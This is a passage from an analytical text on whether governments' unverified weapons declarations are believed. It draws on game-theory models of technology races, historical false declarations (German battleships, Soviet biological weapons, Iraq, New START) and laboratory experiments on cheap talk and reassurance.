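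The demand for inspections therefore makes arming more likely. Some opportunists accept that risk because they can then attack if the attempt to arm fails and hold back if it succeeds.

The messages work only if weapons are cheap enough that some opportunists would rather have the information than a lower risk that the small power arms. Hawks must also be rare enough, compared with doves, for the small power to find a conciliatory message reassuring. In the example, an attempt to arm must therefore cost between about 29 and 43 percent of what it is expected to add to the small power's defense. At 40 percent, about 8 percent of the big power's possible leaders demand inspections. The small power always tries to arm after such a demand, but only 65 percent of the time after a conciliatory message.

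If a small power declares that it has no weapons and nobody believes it, doubt about its arsenal still protects it. If the big power does believe it, an opportunistic big power no longer has a reason to hold back, and the small power has more reason to start a weapons program. A belief that would calm two states in a stag hunt therefore does the opposite here, because the big power may want to exploit weakness. The model covers only whether a weak state has advanced weapons at all, so it applies less well to two countries that each have thousands of warheads.

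### Learning how close a rival is

Two states racing to build a new technology may be safer not knowing how far the other has got, even if neither plans to attack the other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to build something powerful and dangerous, such as a biological weapon or an advanced AI system. Each state starts with a research capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its performance is *x* − *s*, because care slows it down. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

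A state gets 1 if it wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − *η*, where *η* is the level of enmity. When *η* is 1, a safe win by the rival is as bad for the state as a disaster.

The last ingredient is decisiveness, *m*, which measures how reliably the better performer wins. If one state's performance is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

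1 / (1 + e<sup>−*md*</sup>).

A lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 percent when *m* is 6, and 99 percent when *m* is 50.

Learning a rival's capability can make a state either more careful or less. When one state is far ahead, it can take precautions without losing its lead, and the other has little chance of catching up. When the two are close, each can win by taking slightly fewer precautions than the other. The table shows both effects for a leader with a capability of 1 and an enmity of 0.9, in a race that the better performer always wins.

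| What the leader knows about its rival | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the range of possible capabilities | 53% | 47% |
| Its capability is 0.95 | 6% | 94% |
| Its capability is 0.55 | 50% | 50% |
| Its capability is 0.10 | 100% | 0% |

Whether disclosure helps on average depends on how often the states are close in capability and how much they then gain by cutting corners. In a perfectly decisive race, with each state's capability equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is about 38 percent when capabilities are public and 30 percent when each state knows only its own.

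Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure can instead make a rivalry safer when luck matters more, which a lower *m* represents. A small sacrifice of safety then adds little to the chance of winning, so close rivals have less reason to make it. As *m* falls, safety improves whether or not capabilities are public, but it improves faster when they are public because close rivals were taking the greatest risks in that situation. In the case the researchers plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.44, public information is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that.

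Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb required, and extra effort was more likely to decide who got one first. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a race and more dangerous near the end.

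Disclosure can make a rivalry more dangerous, but the Soviet missile program suggests that it can also have the opposite effect. In 1957, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages," and the U.S. Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. An accurate and believable Soviet figure might have prevented much of the race.

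*Sputnik*, the first artificial satellite, is cited as an example of disclosure starting a race. The United States had not treated its own satellite program as urgent, but it launched a satellite within four months of seeing the Soviet one in orbit. This case is hard to separate from Khrushchev's boasts about missiles, however, because the rocket that carried *Sputnik* was a Soviet long-range missile. The launch showed Americans that they were close behind in space, and it also made those boasts more believable.

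South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to the secrecy, but South Africa's neighbors may not have been able to compete anyway.

The model compares a world where capabilities are public with one where they are private. States in the model can neither choose what to disclose nor lie about their capabilities, so it can't show whether a government should publish a figure that its rival may not believe.

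### When secrecy is worse

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps replies that secrecy is the greater danger. States that can't tell what capabilities a rival has, or what they are for, assume the worst, which can start an arms spiral. The race for the atomic bomb is a strong example, since American scientists feared that Germany would build it first. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

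Worst-case thinking would change the result of the technology race model. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that a state without information about its rival correctly weighs every capability the rival might have. In the decisive race above, such a leader chose a safety level of 53 percent. If it instead assumed its hidden rival was exactly level with it, it would cut safety to almost nothing, making secrecy as dangerous as the closest public race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, add that rivals may never stop if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped.

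The two sides therefore differ partly in how they assume states react to ignorance. They also differ in what they assume states would learn from disclosure. It calms a state that has overestimated its rival, but alarms one that discovers its lead is smaller than it thought. The effect also depends on whether the receiver can use the information to attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same volume, notes that openness about AI development may reduce a rival's suspicion while making an attack easier.

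Kreps argues for more than a bare declaration. She assumes that governments can observe things like test results and how much computing power a rival uses, even if they can't see inside its AI systems. She also concedes that a state may lose out if it is open and its rival isn't. Daley suggests that a leader in AI has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects its lead to last, since warning its rivals would weaken its advantage.

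An unverified total does especially little to correct worst-case thinking, because an alarming figure is easier to believe than a reassuring one. A government that assumes the worst about a rival will probably dismiss a low figure that could have slowed the arms race.

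## How false declarations were found out and what the liars paid

The honesty condition depends on the chance of exposure, *p*, and the penalty, *L*. The earlier examples used invented values for both. The historical record doesn't contain exact values, but it does include a few governments' declarations that later evidence contradicted. These cases show what exposed the lies, how long it took and what happened next.

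### Battleships a fifth heavier than declared

On November 13, 1935, Germany's naval attaché in London, Captain Erwin Wassner, gave the British Admiralty details of two new battleships, the future *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*. The notice listed each ship at 26,000 tons, according to the summary in *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (Warshipsresearch, 2025). The Anglo-German Naval Agreement, signed that June, set the 35 percent limit on the German fleet but gave Britain no right to inspect the ships.

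A German navy memorandum, probably from February 1938, gives the real figures next to the ones Germany had reported. The ship listed as "F" became the *Bismarck*, and "H" was a larger design that Germany never finished. Harvard Law School has a translation online among its Nuremberg trial papers.

| Ship | Tons reported to Britain | Actual tons | Understated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scharnhorst* | 26,000 | 31,300 | 5,300 |
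| "F" | 35,000 | 41,700 | 6,700 |
| "H" | 46,850 | 56,200 | 9,350 |

The *Scharnhorst*, the *Bismarck* and their two sister ships were each about 20 percent heavier than Germany had said. The hidden weight totaled about 24,000 tons, almost enough for another battleship of the size Wassner had declared.

The navy reported some of the *Scharnhorst*'s dimensions truthfully. Wassner gave its length as 226 meters and its width as 30, the same numbers as in the internal memorandum. But the memorandum lists the real draught, the depth of the hull below the waterline, as 8.55 meters and the reported draught as 7.50. A heavier ship sits deeper, so a false weight needed a false draught. Anyone with a good photograph could estimate the length, while the draught was much harder to judge from outside.

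Wassner also stated that work on both ships had begun in February 1934, when the Treaty of Versailles still limited German armored ships to 10,000 tons. This in effect admitted an earlier violation, and may have made the rest of the notice look franker than it was. Admiral Erich Raeder, who commanded the navy, later testified that the navy had expected the ships to reach 25,000 or 26,000 tons even while Hitler was approving only 18,000 or 19,000. In the testimony on the Battleship Bismarck Website, he adds that the navy "saw no cause to announce" its plans during the negotiations with Britain.

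The proof became public ten years and two weeks after Wassner's notice. On November 27, 1945, prosecutors at Nuremberg read the memorandum into the record, according to the transcript on PHDN, a French history website. By then the British had sunk the *Scharnhorst*, the *Bismarck* and the *Tirpitz*, and the Germans had scuttled the *Gneisenau*.

Some people in Britain had suspected cheating much earlier, as the title of Maiolo's (1996) study of the Admiralty's technical intelligence on the German navy from 1936 to 1939, *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'*, shows. Their suspicion did not lead to a penalty. According to Weapons and Warfare, a popular history website, Britain made no protest because it did not believe that Germany meant its largest ships for the open ocean. Britain designed its own new battleships to the 35,000-ton limit.

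Germany therefore suffered no penalty for the false figures while they still mattered. Hitler renounced the agreement himself in April 1939. The Nuremberg tribunal sentenced Raeder to life in prison, but for his part in aggressive war and war crimes, so the sentence can hardly be counted as a penalty for the false draught.

### Troops that the two alliances counted differently

The German navy itself kept two sets of numbers. The Warsaw Pact's troop figures are a much less clear case of false declaration, although NATO disputed them for over a decade.

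NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact began talks in Vienna in October 1973 on reducing their forces in Central Europe. For almost three years only the West offered figures. In June 1976 the Pact declared that it had 805,000 ground troops and 182,300 air force personnel in the area. Brady (1981) recounts in *Negotiating European Security* that NATO's estimate for the ground troops was more than 150,000 higher. NATO probably believed its own number, since an internal CIA briefing from that August, *Soviet Conventional Forces and the Military Balance in Europe* (1976), put the Pact's ground troops in Central Europe at 950,000.

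The Pact had a clear reason to understate. NATO wanted both sides to come down to about 700,000 ground troops.

| Whose count of the Pact's troops | Cut the Pact would have to make | Cut NATO would have to make |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's | More than 260,000 | 91,000 |
| The Pact's | 105,000 | 91,000 |

By its own count, the Pact was already close to equality with NATO. It first proposed that both sides cut their forces by the same percentage, about 17 percent. If NATO's estimate was right, the Pact would have had nearly 800,000 ground troops after the cuts, compared with about 657,000 for NATO.

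In March 1978 the two sides exchanged more detailed figures, which showed that the gap was widest for Soviet and Polish troops. The Pact updated its total in June 1980, but the gap was still about 150,000 troops.

Brady thinks the difference may have come from how each side counted. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform as a ground soldier. The Pact counted people who did jobs that ground forces normally do, so a uniformed soldier with some other job would appear in NATO's total but not in the Pact's. NATO asked for figures division by division to check whether this explained the difference. The Pact refused, saying that the West was using the dispute to learn how Pact forces were organized. That could have been an excuse, but NATO couldn't promise that the extra detail would settle the dispute.

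Bluth, who studied Eastern archives opened after the Cold War, finds that the Pact sought to preserve its advantages while constraining West Germany's forces. This gave it a motive to declare a low total, but a motive is weaker evidence of lying than a second set of figures would be. A declaration is false if the government knows it is wrong under the counting rule it claims to use. If two governments use different rules, their totals can differ by 150,000 and both be accurate.

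In November 1988 NATO published new estimates for all of Europe and challenged the Pact to reply with real figures. The *Los Angeles Times* article "NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority" describes the report partly as an attempt to win back public attention from Gorbachev. The Pact replied on January 30, 1989, less than two months after Gorbachev had announced his troop cuts. "East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data", also in the *Los Angeles Times*, sets the two counts side by side.

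| | Pact forces, by NATO's estimate | Pact forces, by its own count | NATO forces, by its own count | NATO forces, by the Pact's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 51,500 | 59,470 | 16,424 | 30,690 |
| Artillery | 43,400 | 71,560 | 14,458 | 57,060 |
| Combat aircraft | 8,250 | 10,659 | 3,977 | 11,205 |
| Personnel | 3,090,000 | 3,573,100 | 2,213,593 | 3,660,230 |

The Pact declared about 8,000 more tanks and nearly 65 percent more artillery than NATO thought it had. A government that wanted only to look harmless would hardly have done that. But the Pact raised its estimates of NATO's forces by even more. The Pact had three times as much artillery as NATO by NATO's count, but only a quarter more by its own. Pact defense ministers concluded that there was "rough parity."

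Counting rules also explain much of this, because each side picked rules that suited its argument. The Pact included guns of 75 millimeters and up, while NATO started at 100, and NATO had far more guns between those sizes. The Pact counted light tanks, which NATO put in another category. It also counted sailors and airmen, and NATO had about twice as many naval personnel in and around Europe. NATO left out weapons in storage because it could not count the Pact's.

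Western analysts also disagreed with each other. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, had recently estimated that the Pact had 2.14 million troops, almost a million fewer than NATO's estimate. Anyone relying on the institute's figure could have accused NATO of exaggerating. So a gap between a declared total and an outside estimate is poor evidence of lying unless both use the same definitions.

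The Pact suffered no identifiable penalty for either set of figures, but both alliances lost time because the dispute over numbers stalled the Vienna talks for most of their fifteen years. In 1989, a Western military attaché in Moscow thought it was too early to say whether the Pact had published the figures in good faith. The alliances settled the question in November 1990 by writing definitions into a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which set the minimum caliber for artillery at 100 millimeters and gave each side the right to inspect.

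### The weapons program missing from the Soviet declarations

The Soviet Union's statements about biological weapons were false under any counting rule. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans these weapons but has no inspections. In 1986 its members agreed on a voluntary confidence-building measure to make states more open with each other. Each would report annually on its high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease.

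The Soviet Union took part from the first round, in 1987. It listed laboratories, including military ones, but reported no work on weapons. At the time it was running the largest biological weapons program in history, which had prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. The program employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, a network disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise.

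Western governments already had one strong clue. In April 1979 more than 60 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 they sent doctors to the United States to present this account. Many American scientists found it plausible. American intelligence had satellite photographs of the site, but they couldn't show what had come out of a ventilation pipe.

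Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, exposed the program when he defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the work in detail. This was about two years after the first declaration and some fifteen years after the Soviet Union founded Biopreparat.

The United States and Britain kept quiet about what they had learned. In 1990 George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher raised it privately with Gorbachev, who denied that there was an offensive program. In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites and came away more suspicious than before. Neither government imposed sanctions or broke off other negotiations, and that July Bush and Gorbachev signed a major treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The two governments were also dealing with German unification and wanted to keep Gorbachev in power, and accusing him publicly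 would have put much of this at risk.

In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Boris Yeltsin acknowledged its biological weapons program, banned it by decree and said publicly that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. In its declaration that year, made on a new form that covered past programs, Russia admitted to offensive work from 1946 to March 1992. The United States and Britain considered the declaration incomplete, partly because it played down how close the program had come to large-scale weapons production.

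In September 1992 the three governments agreed on visits to one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. Western governments later funded civilian research by former Soviet weapons scientists so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. If anything, the institutes that had lied gained financially from being exposed. Russia did lose credibility on this subject, and the State Department still accuses it of keeping an offensive program.

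### Iraq's denial

On December 7, 2002, Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of roughly 12,000 pages. The Security Council had demanded a full and accurate account of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear programs and its long-range missiles. Iraq maintained that it no longer had the banned weapons.

Iraq's claim that it had no banned weapons was broadly right. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production. It found no biological weapons and no active nuclear program. But one type of missile exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometers, as Iraq's own test data showed, and American troops later found several thousand old chemical shells, most of them badly decayed.

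Hardly any government accepted the denial without question. Twelve days after the declaration, Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, called its omissions a material breach of Iraq's obligations. In January, Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council that most of the declaration repeated earlier documents and that about 6,500 chemical bombs remained unaccounted for, though he cautioned that this didn't mean the bombs existed. The United States and its allies invaded on March 20, 2003, after inspectors had searched for about three and a half months and found no stockpiles.

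In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its banned weapons. Iraq declared some chemical weapons and missiles but falsely denied having a biological weapons program. That summer it secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had hidden and kept few records of the destruction.

Iraq denied for a little over four years that it had produced biological agents. By early 1995 UN inspectors had found that it had imported almost 40 tons of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in July that it had produced the agents. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had loaded the agents into bombs and missile warheads.

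Iraq couldn't easily regain credibility, because in 1991 it had destroyed the evidence together with the weapons. By 2002 it could offer little besides its word. Suppose a government thought it 90 percent likely that Iraq had banned weapons, and 95 percent likely that an armed Iraq would deny it. Iraq's denial would lower the government's 90 percent estimate only to 89.5 percent. Some scholars also think Saddam Hussein wanted to keep Iran unsure whether Iraq had the weapons, as the theory of deterrence by doubt would predict, although Iraq's formal declaration flatly denied having them.

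Iraq suffered the heaviest punishment of any state in these cases. Sanctions dating from 1990 stayed in place until 2003, when the regime fell despite having made a declaration that was mostly true. It is hard to say how much of this was a penalty for lying, because the Bush administration had other reasons for war and was much less willing to tolerate uncertainty after September 2001.

### Promises to cut tactical nuclear weapons

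Some unverified statements concern what a state will do rather than what it has. In the fall of 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with thousands of nuclear weapons spread across its republics. On September 27 Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical, or non-strategic, nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. In January 1992 Yeltsin confirmed them and added others, including promises to destroy half of Russia's tactical bombs for aircraft and a third of its tactical naval warheads.

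The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives involved no signed treaty and had no provisions for inspection. By the middle of 1992, the United States had brought home the weapons it had promised to withdraw from overseas bases and ships, and Russia had collected the Soviet tactical weapons from the other republics. A treaty would probably have taken years.

Whether Russia did everything it promised is still unknown. A promise to destroy half of an arsenal means little to a rival that doesn't know its size, and the Soviet Union had never declared a total. Outside estimates of its tactical arsenal in 1991 ran from about 12,000 warheads to more than 20,000. Russian officials have since said that the country cut its tactical weapons by three quarters, but they have not given the starting number.

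In October 2004 an American official, Stephen Rademaker, complained publicly that Russia had not fully kept its 1991 pledge on ground-launched weapons. Russia's foreign ministry answered that the pledge was a gesture of goodwill and not an obligation. The United States repeated the complaint in later reports but did nothing else.

Russia seems to have destroyed most of the weapons. The American government now estimates that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads, more than 80 percent fewer than even the lowest estimate for 1991. The promises were mostly easy to keep, because many of the warheads were near the end of their service life and Moscow was afraid of losing track of them. Fear of exposure can't have mattered much, since no rival could have counted the warheads.

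The weapons that Russia kept are now themselves an American grievance. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

### Keeping to New START's limits without inspections

New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its inspections mattered most for the warheads, because satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads a missile carries.

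Verification ended in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to respect its limits. The next month Russia stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, Associated Press). According to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* of the treaty, the United States announced that it was ready to keep to the limits too. For about three years, each side had only the other's promise and its own intelligence to rely on.

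Russia may not have kept its promise. Its last declared total, for September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year, but the department couldn't establish whether it had. A few dozen extra warheads would make little military difference, and a lie about a total is hardest for a rival to prove when the excess is that small.

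In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired. Donald Trump called the proposal a good idea, but the United States never formally answered it. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. He said Russia had "reason to believe" the United States was in no hurry to abandon them (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*).

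The United States has made no matching promise. Axios had reported that negotiators were discussing an informal understanding that would last at least six months. Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, told an interviewer who asked whether both sides were quietly keeping to the limits, "I know of no such agreement," according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the American government. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere," although the two countries had relied on something even less formal in 1991.

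Little changed over the following months. In August, after half a year without limits, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow saw no point in further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On November 11 Russia and its allies published a declaration regretting that nobody had taken up the offer to keep the limits (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026).

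Eight days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to begin a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contains no steps toward limiting arsenals. Trump wants an agreement that includes China, which has less reason to accept one. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the other two.

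At the end of 2026, Lavrov's conditional pledge is the only public promise about the old limits, so the United States could exceed them without breaking its word. Russia would face a penalty for breaking the pledge, because doing so would give the United States a reason to expand its arsenal too. DiNanno has already hinted at this by mentioning the warheads that the United States holds in reserve. But the penalty depends on the United States noticing the breach, and it is weak if Russia expects an American buildup anyway.

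### What the sample leaves out

These cases can't show how often governments lie or how often rivals catch them, because an undiscovered false declaration looks just like an honest one and can't be included in any list of cases. Historians know that Germany's declarations about its battleships were false because Allied troops captured the German navy's files.

In the three clear cases described here, Germany lied about battleships, the Soviet Union about biological weapons, and Iraq about its biological program. These cases don't show how often rivals expose such lies, because the rate would be 100 percent if there were no others but only 20 percent if twelve more remain undiscovered.

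The governments involved are also unusual. Nazi Germany lost a world war, the Soviet Union collapsed, and Iraq lost a war and had to let in inspectors. Each event opened files or led people to talk. A stable government with closed archives could have told similar lies and kept them hidden, and democracies that have never lost their archives to an enemy may look more honest than they were.

The delays in known cases are also probably shorter than those for lies in general, because the lies that take longest to come out are still hidden. If a hidden lie has a 5 percent chance of coming out each year, it will take 20 years on average. But a historian who looks after only 20 years will find 64 percent of such lies, and those will have taken about nine years on average.

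Honest declarations are missing from the record for a different reason. Governments have published many accurate figures about their forces, but almost nobody writes about them. The American warhead count attracted some attention when it came out, but a history of deception is unlikely to discuss how closely it matched outside estimates. A reader who knew only the famous cases would think that governments usually lie about their weapons. Iraq's 2002 declaration is in the record largely because disbelieving it had such terrible consequences.

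### Exposure, delay and penalty

Even a skewed sample can show that a state can understate its largest warships by a fifth without its rival proving it for years, and that a program with tens of thousands of workers can stay out of a declaration. The sample gives no figure for *p*, but it does suggest what *p* depends on. Captured files exposed the German lie, a defector exposed the Soviet one, and import records, inspectors and another defector exposed Iraq's. Satellites did not settle any of the three cases. A government deciding whether to lie would have to worry most about its own officials, so *p* should be higher for a lie that many people have to know about. Still, the Soviet program shows that even a secret shared by many people can hold for a long time.

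The delays are easier to measure, and they matter because a government may care less about a penalty that comes later. The table gives the time from the declaration until a rival learned of the lie, or until public proof in the German case, because it is unclear how firm British suspicions were. The last column shows the penalty of 4 from the earlier examples, discounted on the assumption that the government values each year at 80 percent of the one before.

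| False declaration | Exposed | Delay | What a penalty of 4 is worth when the state lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological declarations, 1987 | 1989 | 2 years | 2.6 |
| Iraq's biological denial, 1991 | 1995 | 4 years | 1.6 |
| German warship tonnages, 1935 | 1945 | 10 years | 0.4 |

Germany built the *Bismarck* in about four years. It had gained all it could from the lie long before the public proof appeared, so even certain exposure would have deterred only a very small lie. The Soviet delay looks short because the declarations began late in the program's life. Pasechnik defected ten years after the false account of the Sverdlovsk deaths, and Yeltsin's admission came thirteen years after it.

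The penalty varied even more, and it had little to do with how serious the lie was. The Soviet Union broke a treaty on a huge scale and received only private complaints, because its rivals needed its cooperation on other things. The penalty, *L*, is partly the rival's choice, so a state that knows its rival wants a treaty, or wants to keep a particular leader in office, can expect a light one.

Iraq shows how badly false accusations can weaken a penalty. If rivals punish a false declaration with probability *p* and a true one with probability *r*, and the liar keeps its gain *g* either way, honesty pays only if

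(*p* − *r*)*L* ≥ *g*.

With *p* at 0.6 and *L* at 4, the threat of punishment deters lies worth up to 2.4 when rivals never punish an honest state. If rivals punish honest states half the time, the threat deters only lies worth up to 0.4. By 2002 Iraq's rivals were likely to disbelieve it whatever it declared, so the threat of war gave it a strong reason to produce proof but very little reason to declare the truth.

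## What experiments show about who believes a signal

The historical cases show what rivals did after a declaration, but seldom what they believed or whether they had good reason to believe it. Experimenters can observe both, and they decide which participants have a reason to bluff. They can also change one feature of a message while keeping the rest the same. This lets them test the models' assumptions that senders lie whenever lying benefits them and that receivers give a message exactly the weight it deserves.

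### Free talk

In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), Cai and Wang had students play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. The sender saw a number between 1 and 9 and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a response and earned most by matching the number, while the sender earned most if the response was higher than the number by a known amount, the bias. Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but senders told the truth and receivers believed them more often than it predicts. Even with the largest bias, when the only equilibrium was babbling, in which messages carry no information, the students' messages still conveyed some information about the number.

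In their pooling argument, the skeptics assume that everyone will tell a useful lie if it carries no penalty, but some students in Cai and Wang's experiment apparently did not. Foreign ministry officials may have fewer scruples about lying than students, and they have more time to work out which lie would be most useful.

Charness tested Aumann's claim that a promise to cooperate proves nothing in a stag hunt. One player told the other which move to expect but was not bound to make it. Most pairs cooperated when the sender wrote the message before deciding, but fewer did when the sender decided first. Farrell had suspected that this order would matter. The result is discouraging for declared totals, which come after the decision to build.

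Tingley and Walter's *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (2011) studied threats in a game played for money, in which a defender faced a series of possible challengers and could send each a free warning that it would fight. The warnings deterred challengers in the early rounds. Defenders also became more eager to fight after threatening to, whereas in the models free talk does not change what the speaker later wants to do.

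In an earlier set of money games, Quek found that 51 percent of online players and 56 percent of players from MIT gave way after receiving a free threat. Some of them might have given way without a threat, so these figures don't measure the effect of talk. Players with a strong reason to fight were more likely to pay for their threats, so this costly signal was evidence of resolve. Yet receivers were no more likely to give way to a sender who had paid.

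### Costs that receivers notice

Quek later compared all four kinds of cost in a survey of 1,707 American adults. Each respondent read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Some read that X had incurred a cost it could never recover, others that X would incur a cost only if it failed to carry out the threat, and so on. The cost was 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly." Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

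| Kind of cost | Free threat | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made the threat more believable, although for installment costs the gain over a free threat was small enough to be due to chance. Of the four kinds of cost, only the kind X could recover by fighting made a low-cost threat more believable than a free one.

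The respondents weren't necessarily mistaken. Nobody told them what X stood to gain by bluffing, and a receiver learns very little from a signal whose cost is too small to deter a bluffer. Fearon had also suggested that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve.

The ratings of free threats are harder to explain, because they varied with the survey's wording even though the cost was always zero. The average ran from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap of 1.34 points is larger than the effect of a high sunk cost (0.85) or a high tied-hands cost (0.46), so respondents seem to have reacted to the wording at least as much as to the cost. Perhaps any mention of a penalty for backing down made the threat sound serious, even when the penalty was zero.

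The cost of lying about a declared total is a form of tying hands. If people read reassurances as they read these threats, a small lying cost would add nothing to a bare statement, and a large one would add about half a point out of six. States might still lie less for fear of exposure, but their rivals might not believe their declarations much more.

### Reassurance between players who want peace

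In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested reassurance directly, using Kydd's model of how trust develops. Their 321 participants, almost all undergraduates at Purdue University, played 24 to 43 games each with randomly chosen partners. The computer made each player either benign, with stag hunt payoffs, or hostile, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Players knew their own type but only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

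Each game had two rounds. In the second, these were the payoffs:

| | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Defects against a cooperator | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Cooperates against a defector | $0 | $0 |

The first round had the same payoffs multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2. The players couldn't talk, so cooperating in the first round was the only way to reassure a partner. Between the rounds, they guessed their partner's type and said how sure they were.

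The size of the first round determines whether cooperating in it distinguishes benign players from hostile ones. A hostile player who cooperates gives up 33 cents times the factor, whatever the partner does, but gains an extra 67 cents if a benign partner then trusts them in the second round. If a third of players are benign, that chance is worth about 22 cents, so a hostile player should fake cooperation when the factor is below two thirds. A benign player should be willing to cooperate until the factor reaches 2. Between two thirds and 2, only benign players should cooperate, and they should be able to recognize each other with certainty.

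Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative gestures when the first round was worth least and nearly 85 percent when it was worth most, and receivers correctly became more trusting as the stakes rose. Benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate, as Kydd's model predicts.

Pairs of benign players cooperated far less than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and initial trust, it predicts that they will always cooperate in the second round, but the highest rate in any combination was 54 percent. When only a third of players were benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at middling stakes. Kydd argued that initial distrust need not prevent reassurance as long as the early stakes are small enough, but the results don't support this.

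Much of the failure came from excessive suspicion. Benign players defected in the first round 43 percent of the time in conditions where cooperating would have paid better. In one of these conditions, cooperating earned an average of 91 cents and defecting earned 65. Those who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. They did not improve with practice.

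Suspicion on this scale is a serious problem for the hopeful view, because peace in Baliga and Sjöström's model depends on normal states holding back once both sides have said Dove. Suppose that some normal states in the earlier worked example say Dove and then arm anyway out of groundless fear, and that everyone knows this happens. The three groups can adjust if these states are few, but once they exceed about one in seven normal states, the equations have no solution and the peaceful arrangement disappears. The laboratory players needlessly defected at about three times that rate, though they were playing a different game.

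Yoder and Haynes see limited support here for offensive realism, the theory that states assume the worst about each other's intentions. They don't think it is rational for states to do this, and many of their participants did not assume the worst. They suggest that worst-case thinking is a trait that only some people have. If so, a government that wants to reassure a rival needs to know something about who will read its declaration.

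### Why alarming signals are easier to believe

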